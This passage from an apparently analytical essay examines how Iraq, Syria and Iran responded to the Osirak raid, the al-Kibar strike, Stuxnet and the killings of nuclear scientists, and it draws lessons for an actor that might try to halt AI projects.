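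These accounts are plausible, but the scientists gave them many years later and had reason to present their work as an answer to aggression rather than a service to a dictator. Reiter thinks Khadduri probably overstates his case when he says weapons work began only after the raid. The scientists also weren't free to choose. Saddam had jailed two of the most senior ones, one for alleged links to a banned party and the other, Jafar, apparently for complaining about the arrest. Jafar returned to the program because Saddam released him. Anger may explain why the staff worked more willingly, but Saddam's decision to spend billions of dollars better explains their number.

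### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. The political scientist Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter considers the best on that side, argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which it found too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but she thinks that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

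Reiter tests the argument by asking what Iraq could have done with the reactor if Israel had not bombed it. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that Osirak could make about 8 kilograms a year and France about 4, but the Iraqis expected about 2 and the CIA only 1. Tamsett assumes 25, far more than any of these estimates. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. It would also have used up its fuel suspiciously fast. Reiter concludes that France would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel, so Iraq would not have got a bomb from Osirak.

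The uranium route, by contrast, was starting to work by 1990. Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned to build 1,000 more in secret. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

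The weakest part of Reiter's argument is his confidence in France, which sent Iraq about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1980 despite knowing that Iraq might want a bomb. He admits that effective inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to start a secret program anyway, in which case the raid only brought it forward. But he makes a strong case that Israel destroyed a poor source of plutonium and that Iraq replaced it with something more dangerous. The evidence fits Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict better than the claim that the raid stopped the Iraqi bomb or that it achieved nothing. This should worry someone planning a halt, because the same attack caused the technical delay and strengthened Iraq's motive, and the motive lasted longer than the delay.

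### How outside opinion changed

Outsiders came to see the raid much more favorably after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then US secretary of defense, thanked the Israeli pilots for having "made our job easier". UN inspectors soon discovered how large Iraq's secret nuclear program had become, and some legal scholars thought this discovery vindicated Israel. Bill Clinton later said that, in retrospect, the raid was "a really good thing".

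This reasoning was strange, because the program the inspectors found was largely one Iraq had built after the raid. The Independent describes a classified assessment in which State Department intelligence analysts warned that the attack might have done more harm than good, and correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. Specialists' opinions shifted again after 2003, when they could interview Iraqi scientists and read captured records, but by then it was far too late to punish Israel.

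Israel's reputation thus improved mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait, an act unrelated to the reactor. An attacker cannot count on its victim later doing something as bad.

### Compensation claims after 2003

The American invasion of 2003 removed Saddam and brought many of his old opponents to power. The new government had no reason to defend his nuclear ambitions, but it took up his claim against Israel. Trend's *Iraq to pursue compensation for 1981 Israeli airstrike* (2010) reports that in January 2010 a member of parliament, Mohammed Naji Mohammed, announced that Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki and the foreign ministry had petitioned the UN to make Israel pay. The previous November, the cabinet had approved a plan to seek redress. Nahmias, in *Iraq to sue Israel over destroyed reactor*, describes a more tentative step, in which al-Maliki told the foreign ministry to ask the UN whether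 Iraq could obtain compensation. Mohammed based the claim on Resolution 487, which was then almost 29 years old.

The Iraqi parliament's demand for billions of dollars from Israel was motivated partly by anger about the 1981 bombing, but it was also partly a counterclaim. Peskin's *Iraq wants Israel to pay for bombing reactor* reports that parliament prepared the demand after learning that a Jewish organization wanted compensation for Jews who had left Iraq. The demand also faced a diplomatic obstacle, since the legislators wanted the government to sue Israel without recognizing it as a state (Israel National News, *IAF jets wiped out Iraqi nuclear program*).

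Iraqi politicians kept raising the question of compensation. Groisman, in *Better late than never*, reports that in 2016 the deputy speaker of parliament, Humam Hamoudi, said Iraq was determined to sue but did not say when. In May 2019 parliament was considering a law that would call on the government to demand compensation for the casualties and the damage, according to Daily Alert's *Iraq to Seek Compensation from Israel for '81 Airstrike on Osirak Reactor* (2019). Israel appears never to have paid any.

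Resolution 487 gave later Iraqi governments a reason to keep seeking compensation for Osirak, but no way to collect it. Claims against Iraq after the 1991 war succeeded because the Security Council made Iraq liable for the damage it had done in Kuwait, set up a commission to judge the claims, and took the money from Iraqi oil exports. Iraq paid about $52 billion over the next three decades. It never had such a commission for Osirak, and the United States could have vetoed one.

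### Grievance and strategy

Iraq sought compensation out of grievance rather than to deter Israel, since payment for an old reactor would not prevent a new raid. It pursued these claims for longer than any of its other responses to the bombing, continuing even after a change of regime, and they cost Israel almost nothing.

Iraq's weapons program after the raid was mostly strategic. Saddam had wanted a bomb before the raid, so some of the work was rebuilding by another route, and he told Jafar that he wanted the rest to deter Israel. His scientists were more willing to take part because of their grievance over the raid. Iraq's missile attacks in 1991 were also strategic, except perhaps for the few missiles aimed at Dimona.

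Iraq's restraint in the 1980s does not show that it had forgiven the raid, because Israel kept its air force and openly promised to use it again. Iraq never faced an attacker that had given up its power. Acquiring nuclear weapons would have brought it closest to that situation, since Israel could no longer have bombed it as safely. Saddam might have used the weapons only to deter, or he might have felt free to take revenge. He lost the chance to do either when he invaded Kuwait, a few years before his scientists expected to finish the weapons.

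## Syria after the bombing of the al-Kibar reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, and Syria never openly struck back. Israel had announced its raid on Osirak within a day, but it kept quiet about this one. Israeli and American officials who took part believed their silence spared President Bashar al-Assad a humiliation he would have had to avenge. They may be right, but Assad also had other good reasons not to retaliate.

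### The strike

Syria had never told the IAEA about the al-Kibar reactor, although its agreement with the agency required it to. David Makovsky interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike* (2012), a New Yorker article. He reports that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, found proof of the reactor in March 2007. Its agents entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was out and copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed North Korean workers and a design much like that of North Korea's own plutonium reactor.

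Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the building at al-Kibar. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. Bush therefore proposed giving Syria an ultimatum. Olmert feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. On 5 September the Israeli security cabinet approved a strike, in a resolution that mentioned the possibility of war. Shortly after midnight, eight jets dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

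### Syria's changing story

Syria protested the Israeli flight without acknowledging the damage to the reactor. In *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007), its ambassador told the UN that Israeli aircraft had broken the sound barrier and "dropped some munitions" as they left, without hurting anyone or damaging anything, but he named no target. According to UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts* (2007), the foreign minister, Walid al-Moualem, then warned the General Assembly that failing to condemn the raid would encourage Israel.

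On 1 October Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an "unused military building". Gulf News reported in *Bashar speaks out over Israeli attacks* that he reserved the right to retaliate but said Syria was not about to attack. His ambassador to the UN kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing.

Israel partly broke its silence on 2 October, when its military censor confirmed the attack but not its target, as RUSI, a British defense institute, noted in *Israeli Attack on Syria*. Assad used the remaining secrecy to his advantage, telling a Tunisian newspaper that the Israelis were trying to "cover up their failure", in an interview quoted by Al Bawaba in *Assad* (2007).

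Meanwhile Syria cleared the site. On 24 April 2008 the White House disclosed in a *Statement by the Press Secretary* that Syria had been building a covert reactor there with North Korean help. The Syrian ambassador in Washington called this "a fantasy". Assad asked why anyone would put a nuclear site in open desert without air defenses, according to Reuters' *Syria's President Assad tells newspaper bombed site not nuclear* (2008).

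Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site for one day in June 2008. They found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria said the Israeli bombing had left behind. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board of governors reported Syria to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until March 2018.

### The case for silence

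Well before the raid, the Israeli military consulted psychologists who had studied Assad for years. They argued that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. This would leave him what Israeli security officials called a "zone of denial", in which he could hide both his violation and the fact that Israel had discovered and destroyed his reactor. Israel therefore chose a narrow air strike over a wider one. Afterwards it briefed Egypt and Jordan and urged their leaders to say nothing in public. Olmert also flew to Moscow to brief Russia, which had close ties with Assad.

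Elliott Abrams, Bush's deputy national security adviser for the Middle East in 2007, described the same theory in a 2013 article quoted in Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018). The Israelis expected that Assad might have to attack if officials talked about the strike, but that if "we all shut up, he might do nothing". Each day that passed made him less likely to admit what had happened and fight back.

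American officials had given this reason in public as early as 2008. VOA's *Lessons From Syrian Nuclear Plant* quotes Bush as saying he had worried that early disclosure would increase the risk of "retaliation in the Middle East". Senior intelligence officials told reporters, including one from The Washington Times (2008), that their first concern had been to prevent a wider conflict. The officials were also defending themselves, since members of Congress were angry that the administration had kept the secret from them for seven months. The administration's second motive for secrecy was to protect Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice's nuclear talks with North Korea. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice prevailed.

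The Israelis deserve credit for predicting Assad's restraint before the strike. But other explanations would also account for it, and most of the officials who describe the plan either devised it or were allies of those who did. None of them could know what Assad would have done if Israel had boasted about the strike.

### Was Syria too weak to respond?

A month after the raid, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid* that Syria was "no match for Israel's war machine". Syrian officials and analysts described plans for a guerrilla war with small rockets, like the one the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had fought in 2006, but as a deterrent, to be carried out only if Israel attacked again. Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war, and Syria had not struck back in 2003, when Israel openly bombed a suspected Palestinian training camp near Damascus.

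Syria showed restraint after the 2003 raid without any zone of denial, which suggests that Assad would probably have avoided open war in 2007 whatever Israel said. Still, Israeli leaders did not think they could rely on Syria's weakness to prevent retaliation. Defense Minister Ehud Barak wanted to postpone the strike so that the army could prepare for a Syrian response, and Olmert spent the night of the raid in an underground command center that could serve as his bunker.

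Syria's weakness also doesn't explain why it lied about the target. A weak country can publicize its losses and win sympathy, as Iraq did in 1981.

### Did Syria have too much to hide?

Syria's failure to declare the reactor explains the lies much better. Assad could not admit losing it without also admitting that Syria had broken its agreement with the IAEA. He could protest the violation of Syrian airspace but not demand compensation for a reactor he said did not exist.

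At first, Assad's need to hide the reactor and Israel's silence both discouraged retaliation, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The American disclosure of April 2008 partly separates them. Foreign governments now knew what Israel had destroyed, which was supposed to pressure Assad to retaliate, but he repeated his denial and took no visible action. Defenders of the theory that Israel's silence restrained him can answer that tempers had cooled after seven months, and that Israel itself had still not said what it had bombed. But Assad went on denying the reactor long after the disclosure, which suggests that his need to hide it restrained him at least as much as Israel's silence did.

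Assad's diplomacy supports the same conclusion. In February 2008 Syria began indirect peace talks with Israel through Turkey, and by Israeli accounts the two sides never discussed the strike. Abrams thinks the raid frightened the Syrians and made them keener to talk, although Assad had already told Turkey in April 2007 that he was willing. Syria broke off the talks in December 2008 to protest Israel's war in Gaza, although it had been unwilling to make a public issue of the destruction of its own reactor.

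### Did Syria respond in secret?

Assad hinted that Syria had retaliated. He told a Qatari newspaper in April 2008 that Syria had "other means" of responding and did not necessarily have to declare them. After a later Israeli raid on a research center near Damascus, he said that Syria had always retaliated in its own way, "and only the Israelis know what we mean", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Assad hints at retaliation for Israeli 'attack' in Syria*.

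Nobody can rule this out, but a leader who had not retaliated would have said the same. Makovsky wrote in 2012 that neither Syria nor Hezbollah had encroached on Israel since the raid. Syria helped Iran supply Hezbollah with weapons after the raid, but it had also done so before 2007, so the shipments are poor evidence of retaliation.

Syria could also have responded as Iraq did, with a larger and better hidden nuclear program. It kept a large stock of uranium, but the research and storage sites that survived the raid were mostly inactive, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Syria had depended on North Korean help, the IAEA began asking questions in 2008, and civil war broke out in 2011. Any of these may have kept Syria from starting again.

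Most likely, Assad was too weak to want a war and too compromised to make a full complaint, and Israel's silence made it easier for him to avoid both. The silence lowered the chance of retaliation even though Syria had blamed Israel on the first day.

It also kept Syrians from learning how much their country had lost. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst then in Damascus, told Makovsky that people there believed the government's story. A former information minister told The Christian Science Monitor that Syrians were "very angry" and wanted the government to act, but their anger was about the violation of Syrian territory, not the lost reactor and dead workers.

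### What the new government did with the grievance

In 2024, Assad let the IAEA take samples at three places connected with the reactor, and the agency found man-made uranium particles at one of them, Arms Control Today (2025) reported. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave inspectors unrestricted access.

On 17 July 2026, his government wrote to the IAEA and volunteered information the agency did not have, about a cache of nuclear material at an undeclared site (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The cache held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. When the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited in August, Syria was already excavating the bombed reactor. He said in September that it had been "almost completed" and that Assad's officials had very possibly set off explosions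 there to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

The inspectors also visited a site for planned reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. American intelligence had failed to find this part of a weapons program in 2007. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted unanimously to end its investigation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear Activities* (2026).

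The new government blamed Assad for the affair. *Syria welcomes decision adopted by IAEA Board of Governors* (Eyon, 2026), a state news agency report, quotes a Foreign Ministry statement that referred to the "legacy left behind by the ousted Assad regime" and rejected its "concealment, denial and evasion". The statement did not mention the Israeli attack, but Iran, once Assad's ally, did. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published the same day by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, condemned Israel's attacks on Syria and called for the aggressor to be held accountable.

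Syria had not become friendly to Israel, which had bombed its bases and occupied more of its land after Assad's fall. But Syria had more to gain from cooperating than from continuing an old quarrel about the reactor. The inspections followed American diplomacy that had produced understandings with both countries. Syria also kept custody of the uranium and said it wanted to develop peaceful nuclear technology with the IAEA's help.

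Iraq's new rulers had been Saddam's opponents too, but they revived his claim over Osirak. The difference may be that Iraq had declared its reactor and held a Security Council resolution entitling it to redress. Syria's new rulers inherited 17 years of denials and a finding that their country had broken the rules. To demand compensation, they would have had to defend the secret project of the dictator they had just overthrown. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and a later Syrian government could still raise the matter, but a grievance seems less likely to outlive a regime that hid the loss from its own people.

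### When silence works

Al-Kibar had few witnesses because it stood in the desert far from Syria's largest cities, and very few officials in Damascus knew what it was. Israeli ministers signed secrecy pledges, and American planners kept their options off government computers. But the press reported a North Korean nuclear connection within days, and the official secret lasted less than eight months. An attacker trying to halt the world's AI projects would have to hit many well-known sites and would be unlikely to keep its secret even that long.

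Syria also had something to hide. A government that loses a lawful and well-known project has much less reason to help hide what happened. It may still hesitate to acknowledge the attack, as Iraq briefly did over Osirak. But a government can keep up a denial for years only if the truth would hurt it more than the lie and it can control what its citizens hear.

Finally, Israel was willing to forgo credit for the raid. Olmert had told Bush that an American strike would help to dissuade Iran from building a bomb, and a raid that nobody admitted to was a weaker warning. He was also unpopular after the 2006 war in Lebanon, and could not tell voters about the raid's success. Israel claimed responsibility only in 2018, when Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years and was in no position to respond.

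## Iran after Stuxnet and the killing of its scientists, 2010 to 2021

Iran responded to attacks on its nuclear program more often than Iraq or Syria did. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand of its centrifuges, and between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four men connected with the program. Iranian hackers later attacked a Saudi oil company and dozens of American firms, and bombers with links to Iran tried to kill Israeli diplomats. But Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions, so it is hard to tell what it was retaliating for. And in 2015 it signed a nuclear agreement with the United States, one of the two countries behind Stuxnet.

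### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

An Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By 2006, President George W. Bush wanted to stop the work but had few ways to do it. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, explains that Israel was pressing for an air strike, and that talks might fail and give Iran time to expand the plant. Bush asked his staff for a third option, and they proposed a cyberattack.

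American and Israeli programmers then wrote Stuxnet. It sent normal readings to the control room while it changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of the New York Times article that later exposed the operation. One planner told the newspaper that they expected the Iranians to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". The first failures, in 2008, did mystify the Iranians, who had nobody to retaliate against as long as they thought the machines were faulty.

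Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakdowns would explain. Iran had installed about 9,000 at the time, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The New York Times also reported a loss of nearly 1,000, but dated it to the summer of 2010. The earlier date better fits an Iranian official's statement that the virus had arrived more than a year before November 2010.

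Estimates of the delay vary more. Anderson and Sadjadpour put it at over a year in *Iran's Cyber Threat* (2018), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth shows that Iran recovered from the loss within a few years, but not that Stuxnet failed, since Iran might have made even more uranium without it.

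### How Iran learned who was responsible

In the summer of 2010 Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz on an engineer's computer and then around the world, and security researchers discovered it. That November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems, but only for a limited number of centrifuges.

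Iran had less reason than Syria to keep quiet about sabotage. The IAEA was already inspecting Natanz, so complaining would not reveal a secret plant, although the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium.

On 1 June 2012 The New York Times reported, from interviews with participants, that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet and that President Barack Obama had stepped up the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) recorded a similar account in The Washington Post. Neither government had admitted responsibility.

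Some American politicians and former officials feared that this publicity would provoke Iran. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that it was "almost taunting the Iranians to respond". Zenko (2012), in *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge*, called it ridiculous to think that Iran's decision would depend on a newspaper headline. The dates partly support him. Iranian hackers had begun attacking American banks six months before the article, so it did not start the retaliation. It may have sped it up, because the attacks became far more frequent from September, three months after the article, but by then Iran had several new grievances.

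### The killings of 2010 to 2012

In January 2010 a bomb on a parked motorcycle killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran. That November attackers on motorcycles fixed bombs to the cars of two nuclear scientists, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Fereydoon Abbasi. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and in January 2012 a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz.

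Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied any part in the killings, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Iran could replace broken centrifuges, and Ahmadinejad could play down their loss, but Iran could not replace the four scientists killed in the streets of Tehran or play down their deaths.

### What Iran did in response

The table lists the main responses. Each delay starts at the event that most plausibly provoked the response, though which event provoked the bank attacks is disputed.

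| Date | Response | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 to May 2013 | Denial-of-service attacks on 46 companies, mostly American banks | Tens of millions of dollars | 18 months after the discovery of Stuxnet |
| February 2012 | Bombs aimed at Israeli diplomats in India, Georgia and Thailand | Several people hurt | One month after the killing of Ahmadi Roshan |
| August 2012 | Data-wiping attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco | More than 30,000 computers | Four months after a similar attack on Iran's oil industry |
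| February 2014 | Data-wiping attack on the casino company Las Vegas Sands | Perhaps $40 million | Four months after its owner spoke of bombing Iran |
| December 2020 | Law to expand enrichment and restrict inspections | None directly | Four days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | None directly | Two days after sabotage at Natanz |

The attacks on diplomats look most like revenge in kind. On 13 February 2012, a motorcyclist in New Delhi fixed a magnetic bomb to a car carrying the wife of an Israeli defense attaché, much as assassins had killed Ahmadi Roshan a month earlier. She survived. The same day, police in Georgia defused a bomb on an embassy employee's car, and the next day explosives went off in a house Iranians had rented in Bangkok. Anderson and Sadjadpour describe the plots as apparent retaliation for the killing of the scientists. Iran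 denied involvement. Another possible motive is revenge for Imad Mughniyeh, a commander of Iran's ally Hezbollah. Hezbollah had sworn to avenge his killing, and the attacks began one day after its anniversary.

In August 2012, a program called Shamoon replaced data on Saudi Aramco's computers with a picture of a burning American flag. *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace* (Loudermilk 2019) ranks it among the most damaging cyberattacks ever reported, and Anderson and Sadjadpour put the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An unknown group claimed responsibility, but American officials blamed Iran. The likely provocation came that April, when a program called Wiper erased data at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. Shamoon did much the same to Aramco, so it was probably retaliation for the attack on Iran's oil industry at least as much as for Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges.

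A denial-of-service attack floods a website with so much traffic that customers can't reach it. The attacks on the banks were sporadic at first and became almost weekly in September 2012. They occurred on more than 176 days and cut off hundreds of thousands of customers, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The hackers stole no customer data, and the banks steadily improved their defenses.

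In March 2016 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of seven men who worked for two companies sponsored by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. All seven were still free. Courthouse News' *Seven Iranians Charged With Cybercrimes* noted that nobody had confirmed that the Iranian government directed the attacks, but American intelligence agencies were more certain of the government's role.

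The Sands attack had the clearest motive, but it was not revenge for sabotage. In 2013 the company's owner, Sheldon Adelson, had said that the United States should set off a nuclear bomb in Iran as a warning. Investigators hired by the company concluded that hackers had wiped thousands of its servers to punish him, according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014). Card Player's *Iranian Hackers Attacked Adelson's Casinos* repeats an estimate of the cost. In February 2015 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran (The Register's *Iran hacks America where it hurts* (2015)). If the hackers attacked Sands over a speech, the attacks on banks might also have had motives other than Natanz.

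### Was it the sabotage or the sanctions?

The best evidence that the bank attacks were revenge for the campaign against Iran's nuclear program is a secret April 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The memo, *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, states that intercepted communications indicated the attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector", and that senior Iranian officials knew about them.

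The analysts were preparing their director for a meeting with British colleagues, so they had little reason to mislead anyone. But they described the motive in only one sentence and did not quote the intercepts or name the activities. "Western activities" most naturally means sabotage and assassination, but it could also include sanctions, since Western governments had imposed the harshest of them over the nuclear program.

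Other sources do link the attacks to sanctions. In *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, cites press reports that American intelligence agencies saw the attacks as a response to financial sanctions. A former Iranian hacker told the security company Recorded Future that the government had authorized them as an immediate response to new sanctions, and that it was in such a hurry that it hired skilled hackers without checking their loyalty. The company's report, *Iran's Hacker Hierarchy Exposed*, dates those sanctions to the fall of 2012 and counts Iran's removal from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, among them. But SWIFT had cut off Iranian banks in March 2012, and the attacks had begun even earlier, in December 2011, when Congress was passing sanctions on Iran's central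 bank.

The hackers said they were protesting an anti-Islamic video on YouTube, but that cannot explain why the attacks began about nine months before the video became notorious.

The choice of target suggests that Iran was responding to sanctions, because a government cut off from foreign banks would be likely to think of attacking banks. The timing also makes it unlikely that Stuxnet alone caused the attacks. More than a year passed between Salehi's accusation and the first bank attacks, which became frequent only after sanctions had tightened and Wiper had hit the oil ministry. Iran may have needed that year to train its hackers, but a single act of sabotage without sanctions would probably still have provoked a weaker response.

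Sanctions, however, were also a way of halting the program. Iranian leaders had little reason to distinguish between the governments that sabotaged their centrifuges and those that blocked their payments, especially when the United States was doing both. An actor that sabotaged AI projects and then used trade restrictions to prevent rebuilding would likewise face combined resentment over both measures.

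### Why private firms and third countries were hit

Iranian hackers could rarely break into well-protected government networks. Anderson and Sadjadpour rate Iran as a third-tier cyber power whose operators succeeded mainly against poorly defended targets, of which Saudi Arabia had many. Loudermilk suggests that an insider may have helped the hackers at Aramco, which would explain why they punished a Saudi company for American actions.

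Iran also seems to have chosen targets it could attack without starting a war. Loudermilk contrasts the lasting destruction at Aramco with the brief disruption at the American banks, and thinks Iran may have deliberately avoided damage heavy enough to make the United States strike back. Anderson and Sadjadpour likewise suggest Iran did not wipe the data of Israeli banks or hospitals because Israel would have retaliated, which Saudi Arabia was much less able to do. Anonymous groups publicized the attacks by claiming responsibility, which let the Iranian government deny involvement.

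But Iran and Saudi Arabia had been rivals since 1979 and had backed opposite sides in several wars. The version of Shamoon used in late 2016 displayed a picture of a drowned Syrian child and contained references to Yemen, so Saudi policy alone could explain that attack. The rivalry, rather than the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, may also explain some of the damage at Aramco in 2012.

The formula for expected retaliation includes only harm to the halting actor, so it would leave out most of the damage at Aramco. A halting actor with strong defenses might expect little retaliation against itself while its allies and private companies suffered considerable losses. If it cares about them or needs their support, it should add their losses to the total.

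### What Iran learned from the weapons used against it

In the same memo, the NSA's analysts called the Aramco attack the first destructive cyberattack they had seen from Iran. They added that Iran had suffered a similar attack that April and had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks*, which published the memo, interpreted this as a sign that the West had helped improve Iran's abilities. In *Iranian Offensive Cyberattack Capabilities*, a paper for the US Congress, Theohary (2020) found that attacks from Iran grew longer and more severe after Stuxnet was discovered, and warned that Iran might copy parts of such malware.

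Iran does not seem to have copied Stuxnet, which was tailored to the control systems at Natanz. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that such an operation remained far beyond the ability of Iran's hackers, and that Shamoon was technically simple. Wiper appears to have given Iran the idea of erasing a company's data, which required no advanced code.

Iran also had other reasons to build up its cyber forces. Its hackers had already gained experience by targeting the Green Movement, the mass protests that followed the disputed 2009 election, and the government would have wanted surveillance tools even if nobody had sabotaged its centrifuges. The foreign attacks gave those hackers new targets and showed their superiors what cyber sabotage could achieve. Victims of sabotage with advanced AI might learn more if the attack left behind tools they could reuse.

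### The nuclear agreement of 2015

In June 2013 Iranians elected as president Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to revive the economy by settling the nuclear dispute. Iran signed an interim agreement that November and a full one in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement also offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, but no compensation for earlier damage.

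Three and a half years after the last of the four killings, Iran accepted strict limits on the nuclear program the scientists had worked on. This is strong evidence against the view that a sabotaged state will seek revenge regardless of the consequences. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that disruptive cyberattacks between Iran and the United States also subsided after the agreement. Iran still spied on American officials, but it had much to lose by disrupting American banks again.

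Some writers go further and credit Stuxnet with getting Iran to negotiate. As Aanonsen describes their argument, the worm showed Iranian leaders how far their enemies would go to stop them. Sanctions are a better explanation, since Rouhani had promised to end them and Iran obtained relief from them. Iran also came to the talks with about ten times as much low-enriched uranium as in 2008, which makes it unlikely that sabotage had forced it to give in.

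The agreement did not end the grievance either. When American prosecutors charged the seven hackers in 2016, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that the United States had put millions of innocent people at risk by attacking peaceful nuclear facilities, and that Iran had never supported dangerous actions in cyberspace (The Iran Primer, *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*). His use of the grievance as a debating point did the United States very little harm.

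Not everyone in Iran accepted the bargain. The attack on Las Vegas Sands came three months after the interim agreement, while Rouhani's diplomats were still negotiating. The Revolutionary Guards, rather than the president, controlled most of the hackers, and hackers with ties to the Guards broke into the accounts of Iran's own officials. An actor that halts a government's AI project and later settles with that government may still face retaliation from officials or forces within it that opposed the deal.

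### Fakhrizadeh, the law of 2020 and enrichment to 60%

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. Western intelligence agencies regarded him as the leader of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel, and its leaders promised revenge.

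Parliament passed a law on 1 December that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20% and install more advanced centrifuges. The law also required the government to end some IAEA inspections unless other countries lifted their oil and banking sanctions within about two months. Rouhani's government objected that the law would harm diplomacy, but began enriching to 20% in January and restricted the inspectors in February.

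Fakhrizadeh's killing explains this law's quick passage better than its content. Legislators had drafted the bill before he died, and they tied its limits on inspections to sanctions, not to his death. But the killing weakened Rouhani's case for patience and gave his opponents the votes to overrule him.

Iran's move to 60% enrichment was a more direct response. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he believed the saboteurs wanted to destroy centrifuges, which can break if they lose power suddenly, and not just stop work for a few days. Iran blamed Israel. On 13 April it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far above its previous level, and produced the first small amount within days. Rouhani called this an answer to his enemies' malice.

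Enriching uranium to 60% completes most of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade, and Iran had little civilian use for such material. But Iran could reverse the step if it got what it wanted, and talks on restoring the agreement had opened in Vienna the week before. The decision therefore strengthened its bargaining position while satisfying Iranians who wanted a response.

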